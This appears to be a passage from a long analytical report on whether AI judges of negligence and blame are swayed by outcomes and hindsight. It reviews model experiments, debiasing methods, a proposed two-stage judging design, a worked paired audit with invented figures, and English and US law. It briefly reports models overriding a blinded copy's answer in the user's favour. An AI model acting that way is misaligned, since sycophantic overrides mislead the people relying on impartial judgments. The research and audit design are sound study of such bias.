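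In joint evaluation, GPT-4's answers resemble those of the juror who blames Ruth more at the same odds, so correcting the model's estimate of the odds would not change how it assigns blame. But the resemblance may be superficial, because GPT-4 put the probability of harm at exactly 50% for both cases in all 99 usable runs, which looks more like a stock answer than an estimate.

In separate evaluation, 99 of GPT-4's 100 runs gave valid answers, but only 77 of Claude 2.1's, 54 of Llama 2's and 28 of Gemini Pro's did. The averages are wrong if the failed runs would have produced different ratings. The researchers also had to rescale some answers, such as a 40 on a question that ran from 1 to 7. Llama 2's first estimates differed between the two groups (d = 0.60) before it had received either ending, so the outcome was not the only difference between them.

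The prompts also told the models not to explain their reasoning. An AI judge that drafts an award has to give reasons, and these experiments do not show whether writing out reasons would shrink the outcome effects or merely supply a justification for them.

### Why the effects look so large

A large d can come from a wide gap between the averages or from a narrow spread around them. Suppose people rate Ruth's blame at 4.5 on average and Paul's at 3.5, on a scale from 1 to 7, with a spread (standard deviation) of 1.6 points. The gap is one point and d is about 0.6. If a model gives the same averages with a spread of only 0.2, d is 5.

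The models' ratings did vary less, with an average spread of 0.88 against 1.62 for people. If a model had the largest human gap and this smaller spread, d would be about 1.5 (0.83 × 1.62 ÷ 0.88). That is enough to explain the models' lowest d values, but not values near 6, unless the spread on those questions was far below average. That is possible, since in another experiment, which asked about blame for harming the environment, the models' average spread was 0.30 and people's was 1.32.

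Almeida and colleagues also tested whether the outcome changed ratings by different amounts for people and for the four models, and found that it did for all six questions. This test compares gaps in rating points, so a narrow spread of ratings does not inflate them. But a difference between any of the five groups could produce this result, including the lack of an effect on Gemini Pro's blame ratings, so the test does not prove that each of the other models had a wider gap than people did. The results show that the outcome shifted these models' ratings much more consistently than people's. It probably also shifted them further, as the researchers conclude, but how much further is uncertain.

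The two spreads also measure different things: disagreement among people, and the randomness in how a single model picks its words. A setting called *temperature* controls that randomness, and Almeida and colleagues set it high to get more varied answers. At a lower setting, the same models' ratings would probably have varied less and produced even larger values of d, with no change in how the models treated bad luck.

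Their replication of a well-known story by the philosopher Joshua Knobe shows the same uniformity. A company chairman approves a profitable programme, knowing that it will affect the environment and saying that he doesn't care. When the effect is harmful, 82% of people say he brought it about intentionally, but only 23% say so when it is beneficial. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Gemini Pro called the harm intentional in every run and the benefit intentional in none. This shows how a majority view among people can become the only view a model expresses, although the story doesn't involve luck, since the chairman knew what would happen. Models don't exaggerate every human pattern, because Claude 2.1's ratings of how much blame or praise the chairman deserved differed less between the two versions than people's did.

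### Tests of newer models

Recent experiments have tested whether knowing an outcome changes a model's estimate of how likely it was. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, used 90 short everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. In one session, a model estimated how likely an outcome was. In another session, with no memory of that answer, it was told that the outcome had happened and asked what it would have predicted from the situation alone. Hindsight bias would make the second estimate higher.

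The estimate was slightly lower for GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The drop averaged 1.9 percentage points when Gemini ran at its low reasoning setting and 4.0 points at its high one. Jhang had preregistered a test only for a rise, so the drop is a descriptive finding, and its cause is unknown. The models may have overcorrected because the prompt told them to set the outcome aside. Removing that instruction raised Sonnet 5.5's estimates by 3.9 points. Gemini's average shift at its high setting also changed, from −4.0 to +0.5 points, when it gave five weighted estimates instead of one.

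Jhang took the situations from a public collection, so they may have been in the models' training data. The task also did not involve blaming anyone. The results are some evidence that current models do not greatly overestimate the odds of ordinary events after being told what happened, at least when the prompt warns them. The same may not be true when the outcome is a badly injured child. Jhang reports that Malberg and colleagues (2025) included hindsight bias among 30 biases they tested in 20 models, and that Matsuura and colleagues (2026) found shifts consistent with hindsight bias when models compared clinical timelines. The clinical result is closer to a malpractice claim and suggests that knowing the outcome does affect models' judgments.

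The published evidence on blame seems to stop with models from 2023. There may be a test that asks a 2025 or 2026 frontier model how much blame an agent deserves, varying the outcome and holding the conduct fixed, but none has turned up. It is risky to assume that newer models behave the same way as older ones. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) used a questionnaire about moral values to compare models from most of the major developers with a nationally representative sample of people. The models differed from people and from one another, and the differences grew as the models became more capable. More capable models might therefore show smaller or larger outcome effects than people.

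A model can also know how something turned out when the file doesn't mention it. *HindsightBench* (2026) gives the example of asking a model to pretend it is September 2008 and propose trades from that month's economic data. The model's training text covers the financial crisis, so its proposals may draw on that knowledge. Earlier work cited in the paper found that this advantage persists even when researchers remove company names. A model asked whether a bank took reasonable precautions in 2008 would have the same advantage over the bankers it was judging. Ruth's collision is unlikely to appear in any training data, so the problem mainly concerns disasters, corporate failures and other events that people have written about.

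*HindsightBench* covers 15 models from seven companies, and auditing a mid-range commercial model cost between $19 and $30. A comparable audit of blame, in which a model rates the same conduct with different endings, should not cost much more, so expense is a poor excuse for the lack of one for current models.

### What models treat as fault

Several studies show how models judge fault, although they do not vary luck. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) used nearly 10,000 simulated decisions to repeat three published experiments on ordinary people's legal judgments. Law textbooks often explain negligence with the Hand formula, under which a person should take a precaution if it costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Ordinary people give more weight to whether the person behaved as others usually do, and so did the models Arbel tested.

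A judge that relies on custom could be less vulnerable to hindsight, since learning about Ruth's collision doesn't change how many drivers look at their phones. But excusing both drivers because glancing at a phone is common would be a different mistake. The 2023 models rated unlucky agents as more negligent, so if they did rely on custom, it didn't prevent outcomes from affecting their judgments.

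Arbel also found that models are better at identifying which factors matter to people than at judging how much each one matters. The models' numbers exaggerated some effects and compressed others. A system that imitates human verdicts could therefore count the injury, as many people do, but give it more or less weight than most people would.

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) compares the answers of 26 models and 500 people to 25 questions about reasonable quantities, such as how many minutes a traffic stop should take or how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. About half the people gave the reasonable quantity, as the models did, and the rest gave the ideal one. The models' answers mostly fell within the range of people's answers but were more uniform, and some models treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule.

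The questions were brief and had numerical answers, so they are very different from a disputed accident. Still, the clustering persists in models much newer than GPT-4. Patel and colleagues found that the answers tended to favour governments and companies, and were closest to those of respondents who were white, male, older and more educated. If a model judges companies by a lenient standard, it will do so in every claim against a company.

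In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) measured judgments of responsibility separately from decisions based on them. They tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning. In their stories, two patients need the same kidney, and one of them has damaged his health by drinking, smoking, taking drugs or eating badly. On a five-point scale, the models' average rating of this patient's responsibility for his behaviour was 4.43, and people's was 4.42. Most people would give the kidney to the other patient, but the models usually chose at random and described deciding by past behaviour as unfair. Extended reasoning brought most models' responsibility ratings closer to people's, but not their decisions.

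The wording of the question also mattered. The models were much less likely than people to say that the patient was "at fault" for being denied the kidney. An AI judge's answer may depend on whether its designers ask who was responsible or who was at fault, which is another reason for them to specify which of the five verdicts they want. A model may also match people's judgments on one verdict but not another. For example, it could match human ratings of Ruth's responsibility but recommend a penalty that few people would choose.

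These results suggest that some newer models may not mirror human blame patterns. When a patient had no access to information about the health risks, the models reduced his responsibility more than people did. A judge that gives so much weight to what someone could have known might treat Ruth and Paul alike, since they had the same information. But the patient falls ill in every version of the story, so the experiment cannot show whether the models would have judged him less harshly had he stayed healthy, and refusing someone a scarce kidney is different from punishing him.

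### How far to trust one measurement

Small changes in a prompt can alter a model's verdict, which makes an outcome effect harder to measure. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, researchers rewrote 2,939 personal disputes without changing the underlying conflict and had four models judge both versions. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather or adding an irrelevant sentence, changed 7.5% of the verdicts. Random variation would produce roughly the same result, since the models gave a different verdict on 4% to 13% of disputes when they judged the same text again. Retelling the dispute from a different point of view, such as the third person, changed 24.3% of the verdicts.

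Changing the instructions had an even larger effect. The researchers tried three variations: asking for the explanation before the verdict, moving the instructions to a separate system message, and giving the model the dispute with no instructions. The prompts that kept the instructions produced the same verdict only 67.6% of the time, and all three variations agreed in 35.7% of cases. Almeida and colleagues used one arrangement, which asked for no explanation, so another might have given noticeably different results.

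What the parties say about themselves can also influence the verdict. The models assigned more blame to narrators who said that other people blamed them or who admitted to having reacted the same way before. They often assigned more blame to narrators who said they had done nothing wrong, too. In *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026), changing only the gender or pronoun in a sentence changed how often models in all six families tested called its content fair.

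This variation matters because Ruth's file, unlike Paul's, has to describe a collision, an ambulance and a frightened child. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026), adding pride or fear to the same situation shifted ratings of how acceptable it was, more so in smaller models than in larger ones. A harsher verdict on Ruth could therefore be partly a response to distressing language. A control story in which someone gets equally upset over something Ruth did not cause would help separate the effect of that language from the effect of the outcome.

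Counting the direction of the changes also helps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model judges 1,000 pairs of cases like Ruth's and Paul's. Irrelevant differences in wording change 75 verdicts, about half in each direction, and the outcome makes another 50 harsher. The model would then judge the unlucky driver more harshly in about 88 pairs and more leniently in about 37. The total of 125 changed verdicts would be weak evidence of an outcome effect, but the imbalance is much too large to be chance. This method works only if the wording varies from pair to pair. A thousand copies of the same two stories would repeat the same quirk of wording a thousand times, and its effect could be mistaken for an effect of the outcome, however precise the result.

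One experiment with one prompt can therefore show that a model is capable of an outcome effect, but not how large the effect will be in a deployed system, which will have its own instructions and forms and perhaps a different version of the model. Developers have to measure the effect in the system they plan to use.

### An exaggerated pattern applied to everyone

The main risk of unplanned mirroring is that a system gives the outcome more weight than people do, and applies that weight in every case. This consistency is a problem even if the system's average gap is no wider than the human one. Suppose that Ruth's conduct gets an average rating of 4.5 and Paul's gets 3.5, as in the earlier figures, and that any rating above 4 leads to a finding of serious fault. If the ratings follow a bell curve, human arbitrators with a spread of 1.6 points would make that finding against 62% of drivers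 like Ruth and 38% of drivers like Paul. A model with a spread of 0.2 points would make it against 99% and 1%, so luck in the outcome would decide nearly every case.

The result depends on the cut-off. If it were 6, the model would almost never make the finding against either driver. But many legal verdicts are yes-or-no decisions, including whether someone was negligent. When a model's ratings barely vary, a modest difference between two average ratings becomes an all-or-nothing difference in verdicts if the cut-off falls between them.

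Uniformity has advantages. Human arbitrators who disagree also expose drivers to luck, because the verdict depends on who hears the case. A system that treats all drivers like Ruth alike removes that source of luck and is more predictable, which is one of the main reasons for wanting an AI judge. A consistent bias is also easier to measure and correct than one that varies between arbitrators. But these advantages depend on someone looking for the bias, and in unplanned mirroring, by definition, nobody has looked.

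Appeals may not catch the problem either. A second run of the same model will usually repeat the verdict, whereas a second human arbitrator may disagree with the first. Switching to another company's model might not help much. In Almeida and colleagues' test of separate evaluation, the models' average ratings correlated more strongly with one another (above 0.83) than with people's. Kirgis found that models differ in their moral values, so newer ones might provide a more independent check, but this would need to be tested for outcome effects before anyone relied on it.

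Uniformity also does not guarantee that equally careless people get equal verdicts. GPT-4.1 almost always repeated its verdict on a dispute when the text stayed the same, but retelling the dispute from another point of view could change the verdict. Ruth's verdict might therefore depend a good deal on whether a child stepped into the road and on who wrote up the file, but very little on which copy of the system handled her case.

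## Methods for judging conduct without the influence of the result

A developer whose system judges Ruth more harshly than Paul can add a sentence to the prompt or rebuild the procedure so that the system never learns about the child. Remedies like the first are easier to implement, but they still show the judge the outcome and rely on the judge to correct for its influence, whereas remedies like the second control what the judge knows.

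### Telling the judge to ignore the outcome

A warning works only if judges can tell how much the outcome has influenced them and can correct for it by the same amount. People are bad at this, as Baron and Hershey's participants were. In Kamin and Rachlinski's flood experiment, a third group heard the trial with instructions meant to counter hindsight, but its verdicts did not differ significantly from those of the group that heard it without the instructions.

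Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models do better. They gave GPT-4.1 and a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, in versions that varied the person's race and gender. They also ran versions with race and gender removed to get each model's blind answer. The table gives the average distance from that blind answer in log-odds. One unit multiplies or divides the odds of a "yes" by about 2.7.

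| What the model received | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Race and gender, with no instruction | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| An instruction not to discriminate | 4.85 | 2.48 |
| An instruction to ignore race and gender | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| An instruction to answer as if it didn't know them | 9.24 | 5.46 |
| A redacted copy as well, and an instruction to consider only that | 7.25 | 3.81 |

Every instruction moved the models' answers further from those they gave when blind, even though the instructions mostly narrowed the differences between groups. A fault-finding system told to ignore the injury could likewise give Ruth and Paul similar ratings that are both too lenient or both too harsh, and a developer who checked only the gap between the ratings would miss the error. Race and gender are not outcomes, however, and a model may have learned to overcorrect for them in a way that it wouldn't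 for a collision.

Warnings sometimes help. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) studied models that grade text and can see a score from an earlier round. On one summarising task, a low earlier score reduced GPT-4.1's rating by 0.43 points out of 5. The reduction was 0.46 with a warning to disregard the earlier score, and 0.63 with an instruction to reason step by step. On a different task, sorting business messages into three categories, showing GPT-4.1 a wrong earlier label cut its accuracy from 76% to 68%. With the warning, its accuracy was 74% whether or not it saw the wrong label. The same warning therefore failed on one task and apparently worked on the other, so a developer has to test it on the task the system will perform.

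Jhang's study is closer to the hindsight problem, because the information the models were meant to ignore was an outcome. Removing the instruction to set the outcome aside affected Claude Sonnet 5.5, as reported earlier, but raised the estimates of Gemini 3.8 Flash at its high setting by only 0.85 percentage points.

In another condition, Jhang repeated the original forecasting question after revealing the result. The right reply is close to 100%, since the model has been told that the event happened. An AI judge that reads Ruth's file and is asked "How likely was a collision?" could reasonably answer the same way. Its designers would then mistake a correct answer for hindsight bias or, worse, use it to measure how careless she was. They have to specify in the prompt whose knowledge the estimate should reflect, and at what moment.

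Some designers write out the standard in more detail. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, used an AI reviewer to assess medical decisions by other AI systems. The reviewer knew each patient's final diagnosis, so they gave it four rules against hindsight:

- Judge each decision on the evidence available when it was made.
- Accept any alternative that was clinically defensible.
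- Do not penalise a missed diagnosis before the evidence supported it.
- Call potential harm moderate or severe only if there was a credible consequence for this patient, and not merely a disagreement about the diagnosis.

These are good rules, and an arbitrator could adapt most of them for drivers, but we don't know whether they kept hindsight out. The reviewer rated 50.0% of decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% in the physicians' reference ratings. The physicians also knew the final diagnosis, so the difference cannot be attributed to hindsight. A test of the rules would need reviewers who did not know the outcome.

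### Imagining other outcomes

Knowing the result seems to bias judgment partly by making that result look like the only possible one. Asking people to explain how things might have gone otherwise is meant to counter this. In 1988 the psychologist Hal Arkes and colleagues tested this with 194 neuropsychologists. They told some of them which of three diagnoses was correct for a patient and asked what probability they would have given it beforehand. Those who had to write down one reason why each diagnosis might have been right showed hindsight bias less often.

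The exercise probably works better than a warning because it gives judges something specific to do. But it changes only their estimate of probability. A juror who keeps the odds at 1 in 5,000 and still blames Ruth more could list many ways the child might have stayed on the pavement and still not change his mind. Even when the problem is the probability estimate, thinking more about the odds is not always enough, since outcome effects persisted when Kneer and Skoczeń had people commit to an estimate in advance.

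For models, the nearest equivalent in Jhang's study is a request for five weighted estimates instead of one, which makes the model state several possibilities. It had no consistent effect. When the models knew the result and answered the plain question, whose right answer is near 100%, asking for five estimates increased the error of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b by 10.7 points and reduced that of Sonnet 5.5 by 4.2 points. In Jhang's later experiments, on problems with a calculable answer, requesting weights increased the average error by 2.75 points. Christian and Mazor's results are a further warning, because asking a model to imagine its own ignorance moved its answer furthest from the blind answer.

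### Judging the harmless twin alongside

Setting Paul's case beside Ruth's gives the judge a concrete alternative instead of an imagined one. When both files describe the same street, it is hard to argue that it was obviously dangerous for one driver and safe for the other. In the experiments described earlier, the comparison made most people's verdicts more even but widened Claude 2.1's gap on blame, so it can also draw attention to the difference it is meant to neutralise.

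A judge who sees both files may also make the verdicts equal by raising Paul's rating to match Ruth's, especially when the same page describes a badly injured child.

An operator can show an AI system only the harmless twin of Ruth's case and apply the resulting negligence rating to Ruth, which would be awkward to do in a courtroom. However, the outcome can still influence the person or program writing the twin. The writer has to remove the child from Ruth's file, along with the braking, the witness and the ambulance, and a writer who knows the real ending may keep details that seem relevant only because of it.

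### Splitting the decision

A split trial decides negligence before the court hears evidence of the harm, so the judge doesn't have to disregard that evidence when assessing the conduct. At most, this could close the 33-point gap that Kamin and Rachlinski found between the trial and planning-hearing conditions of their experiment.

A real first phase can't hide the result completely. Jurors know that somebody is suing over a flood, and in a road case they normally know that there was a collision. They may not know how badly the child was hurt, and this is still worth hiding, since severity alone swayed Caplan's anaesthetists. The separation fails when the same evidence bears on both questions, as when a surgeon's account of the fractures is also the best evidence of the car's speed.

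With a language model, splitting the questions does not help if the whole file is already in the conversation. In the last row of Christian and Mazor's table, the models had a clean copy of the scenario and an instruction to consider nothing else, but their answers were much further from the blind answers than when the researchers did not intervene. The negligence question therefore needs a new session that does not contain the result.

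### Outcome-blind review and what case files give away

Outcome-blind review goes further than a split trial by withholding the entire result, even the fact that there was one, from whoever judges the conduct. A human reviewer who has heard about an accident can't unlearn it and has to be replaced, but a model can be run again from the start without that information. Christian and Mazor gave their models a tool for sending a question to a fresh copy of the same model. The copy saw only the question, so facts left out of it could not influence the answer.

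Letting the model decide when to blind itself would be a mistake. When instructed to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 used the tool in only 24% of cases, and a third of the questions it sent still contained gendered pronouns. Both models usually accepted the blind copy's answer but sometimes overrode it. In tests where the removed fact was the user's own opinion, the overrides favoured the user. An override does leave a record, so if a system's blind copy rates Ruth's negligence at 48 and the system gives a final rating of 62, a reviewer can ask what justified the change.

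The record itself may reflect the result, which is the harder problem. In *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) examined the case descriptions used to test AI diagnosis, which people or models usually write from hospital notes completed after the diagnosis was known. They compared these descriptions with a reconstruction of what was on record when the patient arrived, using 1,053 emergency admissions and four language models.

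| Text the models read | Correct diagnoses | Correct after deleting diagnosis terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reconstruction from arrival | 25.4% | 21.4% |
| Summary written by a model from later notes | 39.7% | 36.1% |
| History from the discharge notes | 45.3% | 41.7% |

Deleting the names of diagnoses lowered every score but left the gaps as wide as before. The clues to the diagnosis were in the choice of symptoms and in technical words such as "melena", a sign of bleeding in the gut. Rewriting the arrival record as a narrative raised accuracy by only 1.5 points, so the style of the later texts did not explain the gaps. Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison on other patients from the same database and found gaps of 11 and 18 points.

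Some of this extra information is legitimate, because the database lacks the emergency doctor's notes from the time and so the reconstruction omits things the patient may have said on arrival. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the gaps as an upper limit on hindsight. But if hindsight explained even a fraction of them, it would matter to a judge of negligence. An investigator who knows that Ruth hit a child will ask whether there was a school nearby and a ball in the road, and will record the answers. Nobody asks those questions about Paul. Even with the collision deleted, Ruth's file will still describe a street full of warnings.

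A reader who has the whole story also finds the right clues far more easily than someone who has to search for them. In Ling (2026), *From Hindsight to Foresight*, GPT-5.5 correctly diagnosed 73.5% of cases from three facts it had picked out of the completed file, but only 33.1% after making three requests for information without knowing what they would reveal. Missing the decisive facts looks inexcusable to a judge whose file contains nothing else.

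Redaction can itself create clues. When Zhu and colleagues replaced diagnosis terms with a placeholder, a simple text classifier's score at guessing the diagnosis rose from 49.1% to 52.5%. Deleting the terms did not have this effect. Similarly, a reader who sees a black bar across the last paragraph of a driving record can infer that something happened there.

### A two-stage AI judge

These results favour building the conduct record from material dated before the event rather than editing a report written afterwards. For Ruth, that material is the phone log, the camera footage up to the moment before the child appeared, the car's speed, the road layout and any traffic data already published. Chen and colleagues replayed hospital admissions day by day in a similar way. They released each test result only once it could have been known and left out the clinicians' own opinions. When the timing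 was uncertain, they used the latest plausible date, so that any error would withhold information rather than reveal it too early.

In the *conduct stage*, a fresh copy of the model reads this record and answers a fixed list of questions. What did the driver do? What risk did that create, given what she could have known? What would a reasonable driver have done? How far short of that standard did she fall? The system stores the answers with a timestamp. If the policy treats wrongness and blame as independent of results, the model also judges them at this stage.

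In the *outcome stage*, a separate copy of the system receives the stored conduct findings and the medical evidence. It decides whether the carelessness caused the injury and what compensation is due, and adjusts the penalty if the policy allows. It cannot edit the conduct findings. This addresses the danger that the child's injuries, which are needed to set damages, will inflate the system's estimate of the risk.

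A complete lock would be wrong where the conduct is disputed, because the outcome may then be evidence of what the driver did. The solution is to make the conduct findings conditional. Suppose there is no phone log, and Ruth says she glanced down for one second. Using invented numbers, the conduct stage puts the probability of a four-second glance at 30%, finds that four seconds would be negligent and one second would not, and estimates that a collision is four times as likely during the longer glance. It fixes all of this before learning whether there was a collision. The outcome stage then does only arithmetic:

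odds of the longer glance after the collision = 30/70 × 4 = 12/7

This raises the probability from 30% to 63%, which might be enough for a finding of negligence in a civil claim. The collision changes the estimate of what Ruth did, but not the standard or the estimated danger of either glance. The calculation depends on the factor of four, which the model may estimate badly. But because the figure is on record, Ruth's lawyer can have an expert challenge it, which no one can do with a juror's impression.

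### A paired audit with invented numbers

A developer can check whether any of these methods works by giving the system matched case files. In an example with invented figures, auditors take 200 case files in which the conduct is fully documented and write two versions of each, one in which harm results and one in which it doesn't. The system judges every version in a separate session, rating negligence from 0 to 100. The average is 62 for the harmful versions and 48 for the harmless ones, a gap of 14 points.

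The auditors should subtract the harmless rating from the harmful one in each pair and test the average difference. The drivers' carelessness varies greatly between files, and pairing removes that variation. If the 200 differences have a standard deviation of 20, the standard error of their average is 20 ÷ √200, or about 1.4. The 95% confidence interval for the gap then runs from about 11 to 17 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

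Running each file ten times gives steadier ratings, but the sample size is still 200 pairs. Kapetanovic and colleagues collected more than 185,000 valid ratings of only 20 texts, and estimated their uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the texts. An auditor should resample whole pairs in the same way.

The auditors control for upsetting language by adding an equally distressing but unrelated scene to the harmless files. If this raises the average rating by 3 points, the outcome itself accounts for the remaining 11 or so.

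Next the auditors need to know whether the outcome makes the system overestimate the risk or affects its verdicts in some other way. They rerun all 400 files with an added engineer's statement, dated before the event, that gives the chance of harm, and tell the system to accept that estimate. This is better than asking for a risk estimate alongside each verdict and correlating the two, because the system would give both after learning the result, which is also a weakness of the leaf-pile study's mediation analysis.

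| Verdict, rated 0 to 100 | Harmful version | Harmless version | Gap | Gap when the file states the odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negligence | 62 | 48 | 14 | 3 |
| Blame | 66 | 50 | 16 | 10 |
| Punishment | 57 | 31 | 26 | 21 |

Stating the odds removes 11 of the 14 points for negligence, so most of that gap came from an inflated estimate of risk. It removes only 6 of the 16 points for blame, which suggests that the system also counts the injury directly, like the juror who kept the odds at 1 in 5,000. The auditors should also ask the system to repeat the odds after its verdict, in case it read the engineer's figure but kept using its own.

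Whether a gap counts as a failure depends on the policy. A correcting policy permits none of these three gaps. A mixed policy that lets only punishment vary with the result would permit the 21 points that remain when the odds are fixed, if its designers had chosen a difference of that size, but not the 5 points that came from misjudging the risk. A mirroring policy permits gaps as wide as people's, so people have to rate the same files, with each person seeing only one version of each. If their negligence gap is 8 points, the system's 14-point gap exaggerates the human pattern. The designers would still have to decide whether to copy the part of the 8 points that is hindsight bias.

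Showing that a gap is absent takes more data than showing that one exists. Suppose the designers of a correcting system will tolerate a gap of up to 2 points in either direction. With 200 pairs the margin of error is 2.8 points, so the system could not pass even if its measured gap were zero. With 800 pairs the margin is 1.4 points, and a system with a measured gap of half a point would pass. The designers should set the tolerance before they see the results.

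The same files can test a two-stage system. The auditors send each pair through the process that builds the conduct record and compare the resulting ratings. If the gap shrinks from 14 points to 4, the record still contains information about the outcome, and comparing the two records should show where. Files with disputed conduct belong in a separate set because some gap is correct there, and the auditors can compare it with the gap Bayes' rule allows.

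### Lost evidence and guessable outcomes

Much of the evidence about an accident exists only because the accident happened. Police measure skid marks and take statements when a child is hurt, for example. A rule that admits only material dated before the event would exclude the passer-by who saw Ruth looking down, and would leave her own account largely unopposed. But a witness who has seen an injury may remember the car as faster and the children as more visible, so admitting the statement reintroduces hindsight. A clerk could extract answers to neutral questions, such as where the witness stood and which way the driver was looking, but the clerk knows the outcome and has to choose what to extract. Blinding is easiest where automatic logs are good, as in aviation or commercial trucking, and hardest in a dispute about what two people said in a consulting room.

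A judge can also guess the outcome when it is withheld. If 98% of the files sent to an insurer's system follow an accident, a model that receives a file with the ending removed should assign a 98% probability to an accident, and it may infer a worse one than happened. Adding files in which no harm occurred, for example from routine checks of fleet cameras, weakens this inference. With equal numbers of each, the arrival of a file no longer indicates whether there was an accident. But collecting the harmless files requires the same monitoring of harmless driving that deterrence would need.

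The operator can measure how much the files reveal about the result by asking the conduct-stage model to guess how each case ended. On matched pairs, its guesses should be right half the time. On ordinary files, they may be right more often because careless driving causes more accidents. Removing every clue that predicts harm would therefore also remove the evidence of carelessness.

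## How courts, regulators and safety investigators treat results

Courts and safety investigators give results different weight depending on what they are deciding. In England and Wales, the result of a careless act can determine whether the offender is fined or imprisoned. Civil courts require damage for a claim to succeed, but they judge the defendant's care as of the time of the act. Aviation investigators study serious near misses in much the same way as crashes.

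### Criminal penalties with and without a death

English law defines careless driving as driving that falls below what a competent and careful driver would do. Dangerous driving falls far below that standard, and its danger would be obvious to such a driver. Neither definition mentions the result, but the maximum penalty depends heavily on it.

| What followed | Careless driving | Dangerous driving |
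| --- | --- | --- |
| No injury | Fine | 2 years in prison |
| Serious injury | 2 years in prison | 5 years in prison |
| Death | 5 years in prison | Life in prison |

The two maximums for death come from a public leaflet by the Sentencing Council (2023), which writes guidelines for the courts, and the others come from the Road Traffic Offenders Act 1988. If a court classed the four-second glance as careless, Ruth would face up to two years in prison and Paul a fine. A careless driver who kills someone can also receive a longer sentence than a dangerous driver who hurts nobody, so the result can outweigh a clear difference in care.

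The gap between the maximum sentences for dangerous driving that kills and dangerous driving that injures nobody has grown. The maximum for causing death by dangerous driving was five years when Parliament introduced the offence in 1992, then ten, then fourteen from 2004, according to a 2023 Court of Appeal judgment quoted on judges-juges.ca. Parliament raised it to life in 2022, after years of campaigning by victims' and road safety groups. The maximum for dangerous driving that injures nobody is still two years.

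Actual sentences are usually far below these limits. The Sentencing Council's *Causing death by dangerous driving* sets a guideline range of 2 to 18 years. Courts treat every death as very serious harm, so the length of a sentence depends in large part on how bad the driving was.

The Model Penal Code, a template for state criminal laws that the American Law Institute published in 1962, generally grades an attempt the same as the completed offence (section 5.05). The drafters reasoned that someone who tries and fails is usually about as dangerous as someone who succeeds. They made an exception for the most serious crimes. In the 1962 text, murder is a first-degree felony with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment or, in some versions, death, while attempted murder is a second-degree felony with a maximum of ten years. Lewis devised his penal lottery to ask whether such a gap could be fair.

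The Code punishes attempted and completed crimes almost equally, but this does not extend to carelessness, because attempting a crime requires intent. Under the 1962 text, recklessly killing someone is manslaughter, which carries up to ten years, while taking the same risk and hurting nobody is reckless endangerment, a misdemeanour with a one-year maximum. The Code therefore supports giving would-be thieves the same penalty whether or not they succeed, but offers little support for giving Ruth and Paul the same penalty.

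### Damage and breach in tort

Tort law compensates for losses, so a claimant who has lost nothing has no claim in negligence. The House of Lords applied this rule strictly in *Rothwell v Chemical & Insulating Co* (2007). It was not disputed that the employers had negligently exposed workers to asbestos. The workers had developed plaques around their lungs that caused no symptoms. They were anxious, and the exposure had put them at risk of serious disease, but the court held that none of this amounted to damage, so their claims failed.

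Damage decides whether there is a claim and how much it is worth, but it does not change the standard of care. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), two men were paralysed after spinal anaesthetics in 1947. The hospital had stored the glass ampoules of anaesthetic in phenol, a disinfectant, and the court found that phenol had seeped in through invisible cracks. Anaesthetists did not know of this danger at the time, so the Court of Appeal found no negligence. Lord Justice Denning wrote, "We must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles." He added that a hospital that kept to the old practice after a textbook published a warning in 1951 could expect to be found negligent.

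A court can still treat an accident as evidence of carelessness. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a shop's upper window onto a man, and the court held that the accident was enough to require the shopkeeper to explain it. In Bayesian terms, the likelihood ratio is high because barrels rarely fall on people when shopkeepers take care. Ruth's collision is weaker evidence because careful drivers sometimes hit children who step out from between parked cars.

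### Rules that guard against hindsight

Company directors have unusually strong protection. Under the business judgment rule, Delaware courts presume that directors made a decision in good faith and on an informed basis. Unless shareholders rebut that presumption, the court will not ask whether the decision was wise. When shareholders sued Citigroup's directors over losses on subprime mortgages, a Delaware court in 2009 dismissed the claim that the directors should have foreseen the danger, partly because such claims invite judgment by hindsight.

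Under a rule based on how people decided, a court can also condemn a decision that seemed to turn out well. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), directors had approved the sale of their company at $55 a share, nearly 50% above the market price. The Delaware Supreme Court found them grossly negligent because they made the decision in a two-hour meeting without properly investigating what the company was worth.

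Courts have reasons besides hindsight for this rule. They want directors to take business risks, and investors can spread their money across many companies, so one bad decision need not ruin them. Pedestrians cannot spread their risk this way. An AI judge of road accidents that applied the same rule would excuse much carelessness along with the bad luck.

Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence is narrower. If a council puts up a warning sign after Ruth's collision, the child's lawyer cannot use the sign to prove that the council had been negligent, but may use it for other purposes, such as showing that a sign was feasible if the council denies it. The official notes to the rule give two reasons. The first is that people also repair things after blameless accidents, so a repair is weak evidence of fault. On this point the notes quote a Victorian judge's objection to the idea that "because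 the world gets wiser as it gets older, therefore it was foolish before". The second is that admitting repairs as evidence might discourage people from making them.

Rule 407 keeps evidence of later repairs from the jury, but jurors still learn about the accident. In Kamin and Rachlinski's experiment, knowing about the flood was enough to produce a large gap between judgments made in foresight and in hindsight. The rule also depends on someone filtering the evidence. An AI judge that receives a complete claims file will see the photograph of a sign put up after the accident unless its designers remove it. Removing evidence of repairs is hard in a construction dispute, because the repair invoice may be the main evidence of what the defect cost.

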